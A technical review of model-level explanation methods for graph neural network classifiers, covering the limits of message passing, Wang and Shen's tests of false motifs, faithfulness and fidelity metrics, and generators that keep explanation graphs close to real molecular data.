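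Changing how the network is trained is more likely to reduce the confidence itself. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised confident predictions on them. The networks still made confident predictions for images close to the noise, so the researchers searched around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that instead. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated real images, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

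One could train a graph classifier the same way, with equal probabilities as the target for random graphs. The choice of random graphs would matter, as it did for the Others class in Shape. An explanation generator would be a demanding test of the resulting classifier, because it searches for graphs that get a high output even far from any training example.

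## Wrong structures that the classifier cannot tell from the right ones

Even if training made a classifier suitably uncertain about random graphs, it could still be confident about a wrong graph that has the same embedding as a right one. Two different graphs can share an embedding because message passing builds it only from each node's surroundings.

### What message passing can distinguish

Each layer carries information one step further, so one can draw the information reaching a node as a tree, with the node at the root, its neighbours on the first level and their neighbours on the second. If a ring leads back to an atom, that atom appears in the tree again, and nothing marks it as the same atom. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) illustrates that two different graphs can contain nodes with identical trees. The network gives such nodes identical vectors,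 whatever weights it has learned.

Colour refinement, also known as the Weisfeiler–Leman test or 1-WL, makes this limit precise. It tries to show that two graphs are different. Every node starts with a colour that stands for its features, such as its element, and each round gives it a new one:

$$c_v^{(l)} = \text{Hash}\big(c_v^{(l-1)}, \{\!\{c_w^{(l-1)} : w \in N(v)\}\!\}\big)$$

Here $c_v^{(l)}$ is the colour of node $v$ after round $l$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The double braces stand for a collection in which repeats count, so having two carbon neighbours is different from having one. Hash assigns a different colour to each combination. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. If the colours stop splitting before that happens, the test cannot tell the graphs apart, though they may still differ.

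Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that a message-passing network, whatever its weights, can give two graphs different embeddings only if colour refinement separates them. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* establishes the same limit. Xu and colleagues also showed that a network with enough layers can match colour refinement if its layers and readout always map different collections to different results. An average does not meet this condition, because 1 and 3 have the same average as 1, 1, 3 and 3. The MUTAG classifiers average at the readout, so they can distinguish fewer pairs of graphs than colour refinement can.

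### Decalin and bicyclopentyl

*A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives decalin and bicyclopentyl as an example of two real molecules that the test cannot tell apart. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈, and without hydrogen each graph has ten carbons and eleven bonds.

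All the carbons start with the same colour. The first round picks out the two carbons with three neighbours, and the second separates the atoms next to those two from the rest.

| Colour after two rounds | Neighbours | Atoms in decalin | Atoms in bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one A, two B | 2 | 2 |
| B | one A, one C | 4 | 4 |
| C | one B, one C | 4 | 4 |

A third round splits nothing, because all atoms of one colour have the same kinds of neighbours. The test stops with equal counts.

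A walk round a ring from an A atom passes B, C, C and B before reaching an A atom again. In decalin this is the other A atom, while in bicyclopentyl it is the starting atom. Both A atoms have the same colour, so the test cannot detect this difference. A message-passing classifier that receives only elements and bonds must therefore give the two molecules the same class probabilities. If only one were mutagenic, the classifier would be wrong about one of them.

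Fairly simple measurements do separate bicyclopentyl from decalin. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) suggests counting closed walks, which return to the atom where they started. In these molecules, a closed walk of five steps must go round a five-membered ring. Bicyclopentyl has 20 of them (two rings, five starting atoms, two directions) and decalin has none. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024), a classifier based on hand-designed features, distinguishes the molecules by the bond between bicyclopentyl's rings, which every path from one half of the molecule to the other crosses. Decalin has no such bond.

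### How much the limit matters

Real datasets seldom contain such pairs. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) found that colour refinement can identify almost all the graphs in most standard datasets. *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output* (2026) ran the test on 232,191 molecules from the MOSES collection, with colours for bond types as well as elements, and found that the test separated every pair. A complete search of graphs with at most seven atoms, however, found six pairs of different molecules that the test could not separate. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) recommends checking whether a task is really affected before adopting a more powerful network, and mentions properties that depend on counting rings as a case where the limit matters.

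These results compare molecules within a dataset, but an explanation generator may return any graph. If the classifier has a mean readout, it is easy to build a wrong graph with the same embedding as a right one. One way is to take two copies of the right graph and replace each bond a–b in both copies with two bonds between the copies, one joining a in the first to b in the second, and the other joining b in the first to a in the second. Each node still has the same kinds of neighbours, and so do its neighbours, to any distance, so all the node vectors and their average stay the same. But every ring with an odd number of atoms becomes a ring twice as long.

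Applied to bicyclopentyl, this gives two ten-membered rings with two bonds between them. A graph convolutional network with a mean readout has to give this molecule exactly the same probabilities as bicyclopentyl. (Colour refinement separates the two by counting atoms, but an average discards the count.)

The construction also casts doubt on Wang and Shen's interpretation of their explanation graph for Wheel. They infer from it that the Shape classifier detects several triangles that share a node, and they warn that other graphs with this feature could trick the classifier. Crossing the edges of two wheels gives a graph with two hubs and no triangles. Because the Shape classifier uses a mean readout, it must give this graph the same probability for Wheel as it gives the wheel itself. The classifier therefore cannot be testing for triangles as such, though it may well be easy to trick.

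A classifier can also accept a wrong structure that its architecture can distinguish from the right one, because training never required the distinction. Colour refinement determines the number of edges from the neighbour counts, and a tree always has one fewer edge than it has nodes, so the test separates every tree from every connected graph with a cycle. The limits of colour refinement therefore do not explain, for example, the Is_Acyclic classifier's errors on random graphs. The network's maximum readout, which discards counts, or its training must be responsible.

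### Eight false House-X motifs

Wang and Shen tested for learned mistakes of this kind on their Motif dataset. The classifier had a test accuracy of 99.64%, yet it assigned a probability of 1 to GNNInterpreter's explanation graphs for House-X and Complete-4, which did not match the motifs.

In House-X, the purple node is the tip of the roof. The green and blue nodes are joined to all the others, and the orange and red nodes to all except the purple one. Wang and Shen compared this motif with the explanation graph and inferred a rule that the classifier might be using. Under this rule, orange and red nodes should have three neighbours, none of them purple, and green and blue nodes should have four neighbours of different colours.

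If each colour occurs only once, House-X is the only motif that fits the rule. When colours repeat, other motifs fit too, because a node can have neighbours of all the right colours even if those neighbours are not joined to one another correctly. Wang and Shen found eight false motifs that fit. They attached each of these and the real House-X to the same node in each of 5,000 base graphs.

The classifier was tested on 5,000 graphs for each of eight false motifs. It labelled between 2,749 and 4,403 of each 5,000 as House-X, or 66% overall. It gave the same label to 4,990 of the 5,000 graphs with the true motif. It labelled all the remaining graphs as Others.

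The colour refinement limit does not explain these errors. Even for the most successful false motif, the classifier accepted the true motif and rejected the false one on at least 587 base graphs (4,990 minus 4,403). For the least successful, it did so on at least 2,241. For each of these base graphs, the versions with the true and false motifs must have different embeddings, so the architecture can tell them apart.

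The rule is also incomplete. All nine motifs satisfy it, but the classifier's acceptance of them ranges from 55% to almost 100%, so the classifier must also be responding to something else.

Vasilcoiu and colleagues could not repeat this test in their replication. Their explanation graphs with a probability of 1.0 were much larger than the published ones, and they found extracting a rule from these graphs impractical. They could still have attached the eight published motifs to new base graphs, which needs only the classifier. One of their explanation graphs matched House-X exactly, but its probability was only 0.62, possibly because the motif had no base graph. Graphs in the Motif dataset average 57 nodes, so House-X alone is a very unusual input for the mean readout.

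### The seventh Complete-4 motif

For Complete-4, four nodes all joined to one another, Wang and Shen proposed that every node should have three neighbours of different colours. A cube whose opposite corners share a colour fits this rule, although it contains no triangles. Crossing the edges of two copies of Complete-4 produces this cube, so their classifier would give the cube on its own exactly the same probabilities as Complete-4. The results could differ on a base graph, because the cube contributes eight nodes to the average instead of four.

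Wang and Shen found seven false motifs that fit the rule and again used 5,000 base graphs.

| Attached motif | Graphs labelled Complete-4, out of 5,000 | Mean probability of Complete-4 |
|---|---|---|
| True Complete-4 | 5,000 | 0.993 |
| Six of the false motifs | about 3,000 for each | 0.587 to 0.598 |
| The seventh false motif | 2 | 0.0004 |

They take the first six as confirmation of their analysis and do not discuss the seventh. The seventh fits the rule as well as the others do, but the classifier rejected it almost every time, so satisfying the rule is not enough to make this classifier predict Complete-4. The rule does not specify the neighbours' colours or how the nodes further away are connected, and a three-layer network can respond to both.

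The problem is probably how they found the rule. They looked for features that one explanation graph shared with the true motif, but any two graphs share many features. The six successful motifs may share another feature with Complete-4 that the seventh lacks. A good way to find it would be to compare the seventh with the other six, one difference at a time.

The seventh motif also serves as a control. Wang and Shen do not report how the classifier labels the base graphs with nothing attached, but if the base graphs themselves caused the errors, the classifier would have accepted the seventh motif too.

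Even so, the base graph seems to influence whether a false motif succeeds. The six motifs have almost identical acceptance rates, between 59% and 61%, which would be surprising if the outcome depended mainly on the details of each motif. The base graphs come from the Rome collection and have between 10 and 100 nodes. With a mean readout, the size of the base graph affects how much the motif contributes. Wang and Shen could check this by sorting their results by base graph size.

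### What the negative examples leave out

Training on the Motif dataset does little to make the classifier learn the complete motifs. To create an example of the class Others, Wang and Shen removed a random edge from one of the four motifs and attached the rest to a base graph.

Removing an edge from Complete-4 leaves two of its nodes with two neighbours instead of three. The edge that connects the motif to the base graph can give only one of them a third neighbour. A classifier can therefore reject every broken Complete-4 by counting neighbours, without checking whether those neighbours are joined to one another. The same is true of the other motifs, because removing an edge always leaves two nodes with one fewer neighbour.

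A classifier that has learned only this partial pattern gets nearly the same training loss as one that has learned the whole motif. Their predictions would differ only on a graph with the right neighbour counts but the wrong connections, which could occur in this dataset only by chance. If the test graphs come from the same procedure, as they appear to, we cannot tell from a test accuracy of 99.64% which pattern the classifier learned.

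Training on negative examples with the right counts would penalise the classifier for relying on the partial pattern. For Complete-4, these examples need more than four nodes, because Complete-4 is the only four-node graph in which every node has three neighbours. The false motifs from the two tests could serve as negative examples, but retraining on them might only teach the classifier another partial pattern that excludes those motifs. Retraining on fooling images failed in much the same way for handwritten digits.

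Negative examples cannot help the classifier tell a right graph from a wrong one if its architecture gives both the same embedding. A sum readout would distinguish the cube from a single Complete-4, but not from two disconnected copies of Complete-4. Networks that work on groups of nodes instead of single nodes can distinguish more graphs, but they need more computation and memory as the groups grow.

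### A Consistent graph with inconsistent edges

The ColorConsistency classifier makes a related mistake, despite a test accuracy of 99.63%. In its dataset, a single edge whose colour does not match its two nodes makes a graph Inconsistent. GNNInterpreter's graphs for the Consistent class had an average predicted probability of 0.968, but the one that Wang and Shen show has edges of the wrong colour, so its true label is Inconsistent.

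If colour refinement took edge colours into account, it could detect a wrong edge from either end after one round. The training examples are a more likely cause. To make an Inconsistent graph, Wang and Shen started from a consistent one and recoloured $K$ random edges, where $K$ is smaller than the number of edges. They do not say how they chose $K$. If every value from 1 upwards was equally likely, most Inconsistent graphs had dozens of wrong edges, and a graph of average size, with 69 edges, had only a 1 in 68 chance of having a single wrong edge.

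Since about half the dataset is Inconsistent, a classifier that missed every graph with exactly one wrong edge would lose only about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The error rate was 0.37%, so on this assumption the classifier caught at least half of these graphs, but it may have missed many of the rest. A rule that tolerates a few wrong edges does almost as well on this dataset as the true definition.

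Wang and Shen also conclude that the classifier may mislabel graphs with few inconsistent edges, but they did not test this as they did for House-X and Complete-4. One could test it by taking consistent graphs from the dataset, recolouring one edge at a time and recording when the prediction changes. The number of wrong edges needed may grow with the size of the graph, because this classifier has a sum readout. If correctly coloured parts count as evidence for Consistent, a larger graph would have more of that evidence to outweigh.

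## What a high class probability shows about faithfulness

GNNInterpreter's graph for the Consistent class belongs to the other class under the ColorConsistency dataset's definition. Wang and Shen still count it as a faithful explanation because the graphs generated for Consistent get probabilities close to 1. They argue more generally in an appendix that if the class probability is close to 1, the explanation graph contains the features that the classifier detects.

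The motive for relying on the class probability is sensible. The usual alternative is to compare an explanation with a known correct answer, but nobody knows what a trained network has learned. The comparison is also unfair when several answers are correct and the test accepts only one. The class probability avoids both problems because it comes from the classifier itself.

### From a probability to a pattern

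A high probability by itself shows only that the classifier assigns the graph to the class. To conclude that the graph shows what the classifier uses to recognize the class, one must also assume that something in the graph caused the prediction, that a reader can tell what it was, and that the classifier relies on the same thing in real inputs.

If the class is a default, nothing in the graph need cause the prediction. A suitable baseline can reveal this. Wang and Shen defend their average of 0.742 for Lollipop by comparing it with 0.2, the result of guessing among five classes. The choice of baseline hardly matters for Lollipop, because random graphs also scored about 0.2, but it matters a great deal for Nonmutagen, where random graphs scored close to 1.

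Even when something in the graph did cause the prediction, it can be hard to say what. Wang and Shen show a Mutagen graph from GNNInterpreter with five nitro groups and one from XGNN with a single nitro group. They call XGNN's graph less accurate, but their classifier gave XGNN's Mutagen graphs nearly as high a probability as GNNInterpreter's. Since one nitro group barely affected the classifier's predictions for random graphs, XGNN's graph must have either contained some other evidence for Mutagen or been small enough for one nitro group to make up a large share of it, and we can't tell which from the probability.

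Wang and Shen accept that a classifier may look for several features in one class. They suggest running the generator repeatedly from different random starting points, which takes less than a minute per run. This should uncover some of those features, but every run uses the same objective and penalties, so a feature that the penalties discourage could stay hidden however many graphs one generates. Saha and Bandyopadhyay likewise warn that high-scoring explanations may be pathological or may miss some of the motifs a classifier recognises, and they propose a criterion called sufficiency risk to address this.

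The feature may also never occur in real data. *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Lv and Chen, 2023) shows an XGNN graph for Mutagen in which one oxygen has four neighbours and another has six. (XGNN's valency rule should have prevented this, so Lv and Chen may have run it without the rule.) If the six-neighbour oxygen made the classifier confident, all the classifier's predictions on the dataset must depend on other features, because no compound in MUTAG has such an atom.

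Lv and Chen also give an example with the opposite fault. GNNExplainer, the instance-level method, picked out a carbon ring with a nitro group as an explanation for Mutagen. Their classifier gives this pattern alone a Mutagen probability of 0.99998. The pattern occurs in 91.2% of the mutagens, but also in 84.1% of the nonmutagens. Those percentages fit 114 of the 125 mutagens and 53 of the 63 nonmutagens, so 68.3% of the compounds with the pattern are mutagens, against 66.5% of the whole dataset. Knowing that a compound contains the pattern therefore barely helps to predict its class. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, it also labels most of those 53 compounds Nonmutagen, even though it labels the pattern alone Mutagen with near certainty.

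### Faithful on which inputs?

Implausible explanation graphs can be useful because they can warn users about flaws in a classifier. When Wang and Shen's explanation graph for House-X did not match the true motif, they took the mismatch as a "red flag" about the classifier, and the false motifs they then built often fooled it. A generator restricted to plausible graphs might have drawn the true House-X and given the user no warning. Such warnings matter because a classifier may be applied to graphs unlike its training data. For example, a chemist might use a program to propose new molecules and keep the ones the classifier rates most highly. This search is much like the one an explanation generator performs, and it can produce the same strange graphs.

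Wang and Shen also argue against such graphs. They doubt that the Mutagen graphs generated without the similarity term, which had higher logits but no nitro groups, reveal much about how the model reasons over the true data distribution, "which is what we actually care about". Someone who wants to know why the classifier called a set of compounds mutagenic needs an explanation that refers to something in those compounds. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023) includes this requirement in its definition of a model-level explanation graph, which must be a distinctive pattern that is common among the graphs assigned to the class and that the classifier also assigns to that class. Lv and Chen add that the pattern should discriminate between the classes. They also worry that users who see an impossible molecule will reject a classifier that works well.

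In *GNNAnatomy*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) object that a pattern common in a class may not distinguish it from the others. They also doubt that one pattern can represent a whole class. For example, fused rings might distinguish the mutagens in one set of molecules, while a nitro group on a carbon ring might do so in another. In a revised version of the paper, Lu and colleagues add that methods which maximise confidence may overlook patterns that the classifier has only partly learned. This seems likely when the number of nodes is limited, because a search would use them for whatever raises the output most. A pattern with a modest effect could decide many real borderline cases and never appear in the optimised graph.

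Wang and Shen tested what the odd House-X graph suggested, but they did not test whatever raised the logit in the odd Mutagen graphs. Their results therefore don't show whether the Mutagen graphs reveal a weakness that would ever affect a molecule. This difference is a reason to treat the House-X graph as a discovery and a Mutagen graph as uninformative.

The two positions agree that an explanation should match what the classifier computes, but they measure the match on different inputs. Suppose that a reader turns an explanation into a rule $R$, which predicts a class for any graph. One can then define its faithfulness on a collection of graphs $D$ as the proportion for which the rule agrees with the classifier $f$:

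$$F_D(R) = \Pr_{G \sim D}\big[R(G) = f(G)\big]$$

A classifier might predict Mutagen whenever a graph has three fused rings or an oxygen with six neighbours. The rule "Mutagen if there are three fused rings" could then agree with it on every molecule in MUTAG, but nearly always fail on the output of an unconstrained generator. The rule "Mutagen if an oxygen has six neighbours" might nearly always succeed on that output, but it would miss every Mutagen prediction in MUTAG. Each rule describes part of what the classifier does, and either can mislead a user who isn't told which graphs it covers.

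Lv and Chen's terminology makes this harder to see. They define the faithfulness of an explanation graph as the probability that the classifier gives it for the target class, which amounts to testing the explanation on itself. They require agreement with the data separately, and they object to XGNN's impossible molecule because it fails that requirement, not because it is unfaithful in their sense.

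There has been a similar dispute about image networks. Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates one unit of a network, and its users take the result to show what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked whether a standard image classifier, Inception-V1, processes such images in the same way as photographs. In the first two thirds of its layers, visualisations and photographs of the same class produced activations about as dissimilar as those produced by photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The researchers also built a small circuit into the network that made the visualisations show unrelated patterns, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They then proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs maximise and minimise a unit's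 activation does not guarantee that one can tell whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They still recommend the method for exploring a network, alongside real examples, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. Their comparison of layers would be easy to adapt to explanation graphs.

### Testing a pattern inside real graphs

To test whether a proposed pattern affects predictions on real inputs, a researcher can insert it into real graphs that the classifier assigns to another class and remove it from real graphs that the classifier assigns to the target class. If the classifier relies on the pattern, insertion should move the prediction towards the target class and removal should move it away.

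The size of the change means little without a control, because any insertion also makes the graph larger. A fair control attaches a random group with the same number of nodes and edges at the same place. The effect of a pattern $M$ is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[d(G_i + M) - d(G_i + R_i)\Big]$$

where $G_i$ is a real graph, $R_i$ is the random group attached to it, and $d$ is the logit difference in favour of the target class. The formula uses logits because softmax can hide large changes.

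The invented classifier measures the share $s$ of atoms in nitro groups and computes $d = 15s - 7.5$. The example starts with an 18-atom molecule that has two nitro groups.

| Change to the molecule | Share of atoms in nitro groups | Logit difference | Probability of Mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 18 | −2.50 | 0.08 |
| Add a nitro group | 9 of 21 | −1.07 | 0.26 |
| Add three other atoms | 6 of 21 | −3.21 | 0.04 |

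The nitro group raises the logit difference by 1.43 relative to the original molecule and by 2.14 relative to the control. The second figure better measures the nitro group's own contribution. Without a control, the three other atoms would look like evidence for Nonmutagen, although they affect this classifier's output only through the total atom count.

MUTAG is well suited to insertions. Its graphs leave out hydrogen, so attaching a nitro group to a ring carbon with two neighbours usually represents replacing a hydrogen atom, and the result is a possible compound. A carboxyl group would be a useful second control because, without its hydrogen, it has the same shape as a nitro group, with carbon in place of nitrogen. It would also test the pattern of two oxygens joined to one carbon, which Lv and Chen present as a high-quality explanation for Mutagen. Their classifier gives this pattern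 a probability of 1.0, and in MUTAG it occurs only in mutagens. But a graph of three atoms is nothing like a MUTAG molecule, so the probability alone is weak evidence. If adding carboxyl groups to real molecules raised the probability of Mutagen as much as adding nitro groups did, the classifier would probably be responding to the pair of oxygens.

Removing a nitro group is more awkward, because a compound that loses its only one becomes a graph unlike any in the dataset. Compounds with two or more nitro groups avoid this problem, since at least one remains. Removing a different group of similar size from the same compound would be the control.

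If inserting the pattern and removing it both have a clear effect, the classifier relies on the pattern in real graphs. Inserting a pattern like the six-neighbour oxygen might change many predictions, but no real graph contains one to remove. The explanation graph would then be a useful warning about unusual inputs, as Wang and Shen would say, but would not explain any of the classifier's ordinary predictions. If even insertion had no effect, the high probability must have depended on something else in the explanation graph, or on the pattern appearing there without its usual surroundings.

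Wang and Shen's experiments come fairly close to this design. Their House-X and Complete-4 tests used realistic base graphs but no random groups of equal size. Their MUTAG test included such groups but attached them to random graphs. They say the MUTAG experiment proves that their explanations are faithful. It is good evidence for random graphs with nitro groups attached, but the same experiment on real molecules could give a different result.

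Lu and colleagues start from real graphs. Their system uses the 29 graphlets (small connected graphs without node labels) that have three to five nodes. For each real graph, it estimates how common each graphlet is among sampled subgraphs of the same size. It then correlates these frequencies with the classifier's predictions across a group of graphs that the user selects. To check a highly ranked graphlet, it removes the graphlet from the original graphs and measures the change in confidence.

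Nitrobenzene has 14 connected groups of four atoms. Twelve are chains and two are stars, so the frequency of the star is 0.14. One star is centred on the nitrogen and the other on the carbon next to it. Since graphlets carry no labels, the method cannot distinguish them, and it would also count a star wherever two carbon rings are fused. Leaving out labels suits datasets in which only the graph structure matters, but it limits what the method can show about nitro groups.

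The correlations come from unaltered graphs, so they don't require running the classifier on unfamiliar inputs. However, a graphlet may correlate with the prediction only because it tends to occur alongside what the classifier uses. Removing the graphlet tests for a causal effect, but it also alters the graph.

*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to networks that learn typical patterns for each class during training. Masking a class's important patterns in the input graphs should change the predictions substantially. The paper reports that the patterns learned by two earlier networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, fail this test as explanations of a class. This suggests that a pattern can help to classify individual graphs without being essential to the class as a whole. However, the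 size of the change also depends partly on how the classifier handles incomplete graphs.

### The fault in deletion-based fidelity

Many studies rely on deletion alone and call the result fidelity. One version deletes the explanation from a graph and measures how far the class probability falls. Another deletes everything except the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Both versions use the classifier's prediction on a graph that may be off-distribution, which is also the problem with generated explanation graphs.

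In *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with the nitro group, which has only two edges. They say that MUTAG molecules usually have hundreds of edges, but the average is about 20. Even that tenfold difference is enough to make predictions on the fragment unreliable.

Testing an explanation by deleting it can also mislead. Lv and Chen's classifier gives a Mutagen probability of 0.99998 to a six-carbon ring with a nitro group, but only 0.0028 to the ring alone. This drop could reflect the importance of the nitro group, the unfamiliarity of the bare ring, or both. The bare ring resembles no compound in MUTAG, and a classifier that defaults to Nonmutagen might give a similarly low probability to many other unfamiliar graphs.

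*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a molecule that a classifier labels mutagenic, where the correct explanation is the amino group. The classifier still predicts "mutagenic" when given only a carbon and a chlorine, which are not responsible. A metric that deletes everything except the proposed explanation would therefore wrongly rate the carbon and chlorine as a good explanation.

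One possible remedy is to have a generative model fill in the missing part of the molecule. Fang and colleagues object that the patterns this model has learned then affect the score. In the larger Mutagenicity dataset, they say, molecules with chlorine always contain an amino group too. A generator trained on these molecules will tend to add an amino group to the carbon and chlorine, and this addition will affect the classifier's output.

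Their own metric, called OAR, leaves the explanation in its original graph and randomly adds or deletes edges elsewhere. If the explanation contains what the classifier needs, these changes should not affect the prediction much. For an explanation $G_s$, the basic measure is

$$\delta^*_{G_s} = \mathbb{E}_{G'}\big[f(G')_c - y_c\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the original probability of the predicted class and $f(G')_c$ is its probability in the altered graph $G'$. A value near zero indicates a good explanation.

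Random changes to a molecule can also produce impossible graphs, so Fang and colleagues weight the predictions. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph and then tries to reconstruct it, on the original dataset, and give little weight to graphs that it reconstructs poorly. Suppose the original probability is 0.95 and three altered versions get 0.93, 0.91 and 0.20. The plain average is 0.68, which suggests a poor explanation. But suppose the third version has a broken ring and gets a weight of 0.10, while the others get 0.45 each. The weighted average is then 0.85.

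A simpler version, SimOAR, drops the autoencoder and limits the number of changes instead. This saves time, because training the autoencoder took 93.7% of OAR's running time on a dataset of 70,000 graphs. It also avoids a problem that Lu and colleagues raise about explanation methods in general, that a network used to explain another network must itself be trusted. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR for this reason as well.

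To compare the metrics, they ranked six instance-level explanation methods by recall, the proportion of the annotated correct edges that each method finds. They then calculated how often each metric put a pair of methods in the same order as recall did, where chance would give 0.5.

| Dataset | Deletion | Filling in with a generative model | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
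| TR3 (synthetic) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-sp (images of digits as graphs) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Six methods make only 15 pairs, so the deletion metric's 0.73 on Mutagenicity means it got 11 right, while OAR got all 15. The difference on MNIST-sp is much harder to attribute to chance. Fang and colleagues also scored fragments chosen at random from the graphs. OAR's scores generally rose with recall, but the deletion scores tended to fall among fragments with high recall.

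Recall is a questionable standard, though, because it measures agreement with the annotated answer, not with the classifier. Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* warns that a trained network may use an entirely different rationale from the one that produced the labels. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations may not match the classifier's decision process exactly. If a classifier had learned to use chlorine instead of the amino group, a faithful explanation would have low recall, and a metric that followed recall closely would wrongly rate it as unfaithful.

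OAR scores can also be misleading for default classes. In the house and ring example, the network predicts Cycle whenever it finds no house. One could choose any single node as the explanation, keep it fixed and randomly change edges elsewhere. These changes would rarely build a house and alter the prediction, so the node would get an excellent score. Scoring a random fragment of equal size would expose the problem, because the fragment would do just as well.

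## Methods that keep explanation graphs close to real data

An explanation of a classifier's ordinary predictions has to refer to something that occurs in real graphs. XGNN and GNNInterpreter often produce graphs with no connection to real ones, because valency rules and embedding similarity restrict their searches only loosely. Later methods restrict the search more tightly by generating graphs from a learned model of the data, assembling them from pieces of real graphs, or selecting patterns that the dataset contains.

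### Generators that learn what real graphs look like

GIN-Graph, by Yue and colleagues, is a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a random vector into an adjacency matrix and a feature matrix, and a discriminator learns to tell the resulting graphs from real ones. The classifier under study supplies a second signal, so training chooses the generator's weights by

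$$\theta_G = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\big(L_G + \lambda\,L_c(f(\hat g), c)\big)$$

$L_G$ is low when the discriminator rates the generated graph $\hat g$ as real. $L_c$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. Once the class probability is close to 1, $L_c$ can hardly fall further, so moving away from the data for slightly more confidence improves GIN-Graph's objective less than that of GNNInterpreter, which maximises a logit.

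Yue and colleagues also discard graphs whose ratio of edges to nodes is more than three standard deviations from the class average. For the Nonmutagen class, the average is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.044, so a path of 18 atoms, with a ratio of 0.94, is discarded. A molecule with randomly rewired bonds would pass, because rewiring doesn't change the number of bonds.

On MUTAG, GIN-Graph's explanation graphs consisted mostly of carbon, as real molecules do. Yue and colleagues score graphs from 0 to 1 by combining class probability, embedding similarity and the edge ratio. GIN-Graph's best 100 Mutagen graphs averaged 0.876, compared with 0.417 for GNNInterpreter's. For the best 100 Nonmutagen graphs, the averages were 0.751 and 0.675. Neither generator showed both the nitro group and the amino group, which Yue and colleagues regard as the marks of a mutagen. However, the mere presence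 of a nitro group cannot distinguish mutagens in MUTAG.

When the important pattern is much smaller than the graph, Yue and colleagues first prune the real graphs. They remove some nodes, typically a tenth, and check the classifier's output before accepting the cut. They write that a cut is accepted if the class probability falls, which is presumably a slip, since the aim is to remove irrelevant nodes. With pruning, GIN-Graph generated all four motifs of the Motif dataset correctly. Even the heaviest pruning never left a bare motif, and they infer that the motifs alone do not maximise the class probability. This fits the replication of *GNNInterpreter*, where a perfect House-X on its own got a class probability of only 0.62.

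Pruning worked less well on other datasets. On MUTAG it could break the carbon rings, so a generator trained on the pruned graphs would learn unrealistic chemistry. On two of the three Cyclicity classes, GIN-Graph's ten best graphs averaged below 0.01 on its developers' score, although the developers describe the graphs as acceptable.

*D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model. It randomly flips edges of real graphs, at increasing levels of noise, and trains a denoising network to recover the originals. For model-level explanations, this training doesn't use the classifier. To explain a class, D4Explainer starts from a random graph in which every possible edge has a probability of one half. The denoising network generates $K$ clean candidates. D4Explainer keeps the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability for that class, then adds noise again, slightly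 less than before. It repeats these steps $T$ times.

The paper calls one of its molecular datasets Mutag, a name researchers use for both MUTAG and Mutagenicity. D4Explainer's eight-atom graphs reached an average class probability of 0.920, against 0.875 for XGNN's. With six atoms, the averages were 0.832 and 0.523. If the paper counts every edge twice, its reported densities imply about ten edges for D4Explainer's eight-atom graphs and 14 for XGNN's. Counting each edge once would give XGNN's six-atom graphs 19 edges, when only 15 are possible. Ten edges on eight atoms is still more per atom than in the average molecule of either dataset, and a connected graph of that size has three independent cycles.

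D4Explainer makes the structure of explanation graphs more realistic, but not fully realistic. Chen and colleagues compare the degrees, clustering and spectra of its output with those of the data, but the graphs they compare are counterfactual explanations, which start from a real graph. The diffusion also applies only to edges, and they leave node and edge features to future work.

*Graphon-Explainer* (Saha and Bandyopadhyay, 2024) learns a graphon for each class, which is a symmetric function $W(x, y)$ that acts as the weighted adjacency matrix of an infinitely large graph. The standard way to sample a graph from it is to give each node a random position between 0 and 1 and join nodes at positions $x$ and $y$ with probability $W(x, y)$. The method can also generate graphs near the decision boundary by interpolating between the graphons of two classes. Such graphs could be more useful than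 another confident example when one class is the classifier's default prediction.

Graphons seem a poor fit for molecules, though, because the standard procedure draws each edge independently once the positions are fixed. For a graph of 18 atoms, the simplest graphon, a constant, needs $W$ = 0.13 to produce 20 edges on average. Each atom then has about a 6% chance of having five or more neighbours, so a graph contains about one such atom on average. A learned graphon will not be constant, but independent draws still cannot enforce an exact limit on neighbours.

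*Gen-GraphEx*, a newer generator, aims at in-distribution graphs without access to the classifier's hidden layers. GNNInterpreter needs that access for its similarity term.

### Molecules built from real parts

*MAGE* (Yu and Gao, 2024) builds explanation graphs only from motifs, which it gets by cutting the dataset's molecules at the bonds that join rings to other groups. It would split nitrobenzene, for example, into a carbon ring and a nitro group. For each molecule, MAGE then learns a weight for each motif so that the weighted average of the motifs' embeddings gets the same prediction as the whole molecule. Motifs with high weights in molecules that the classifier assigns to a class become the building blocks for that class's explanations.

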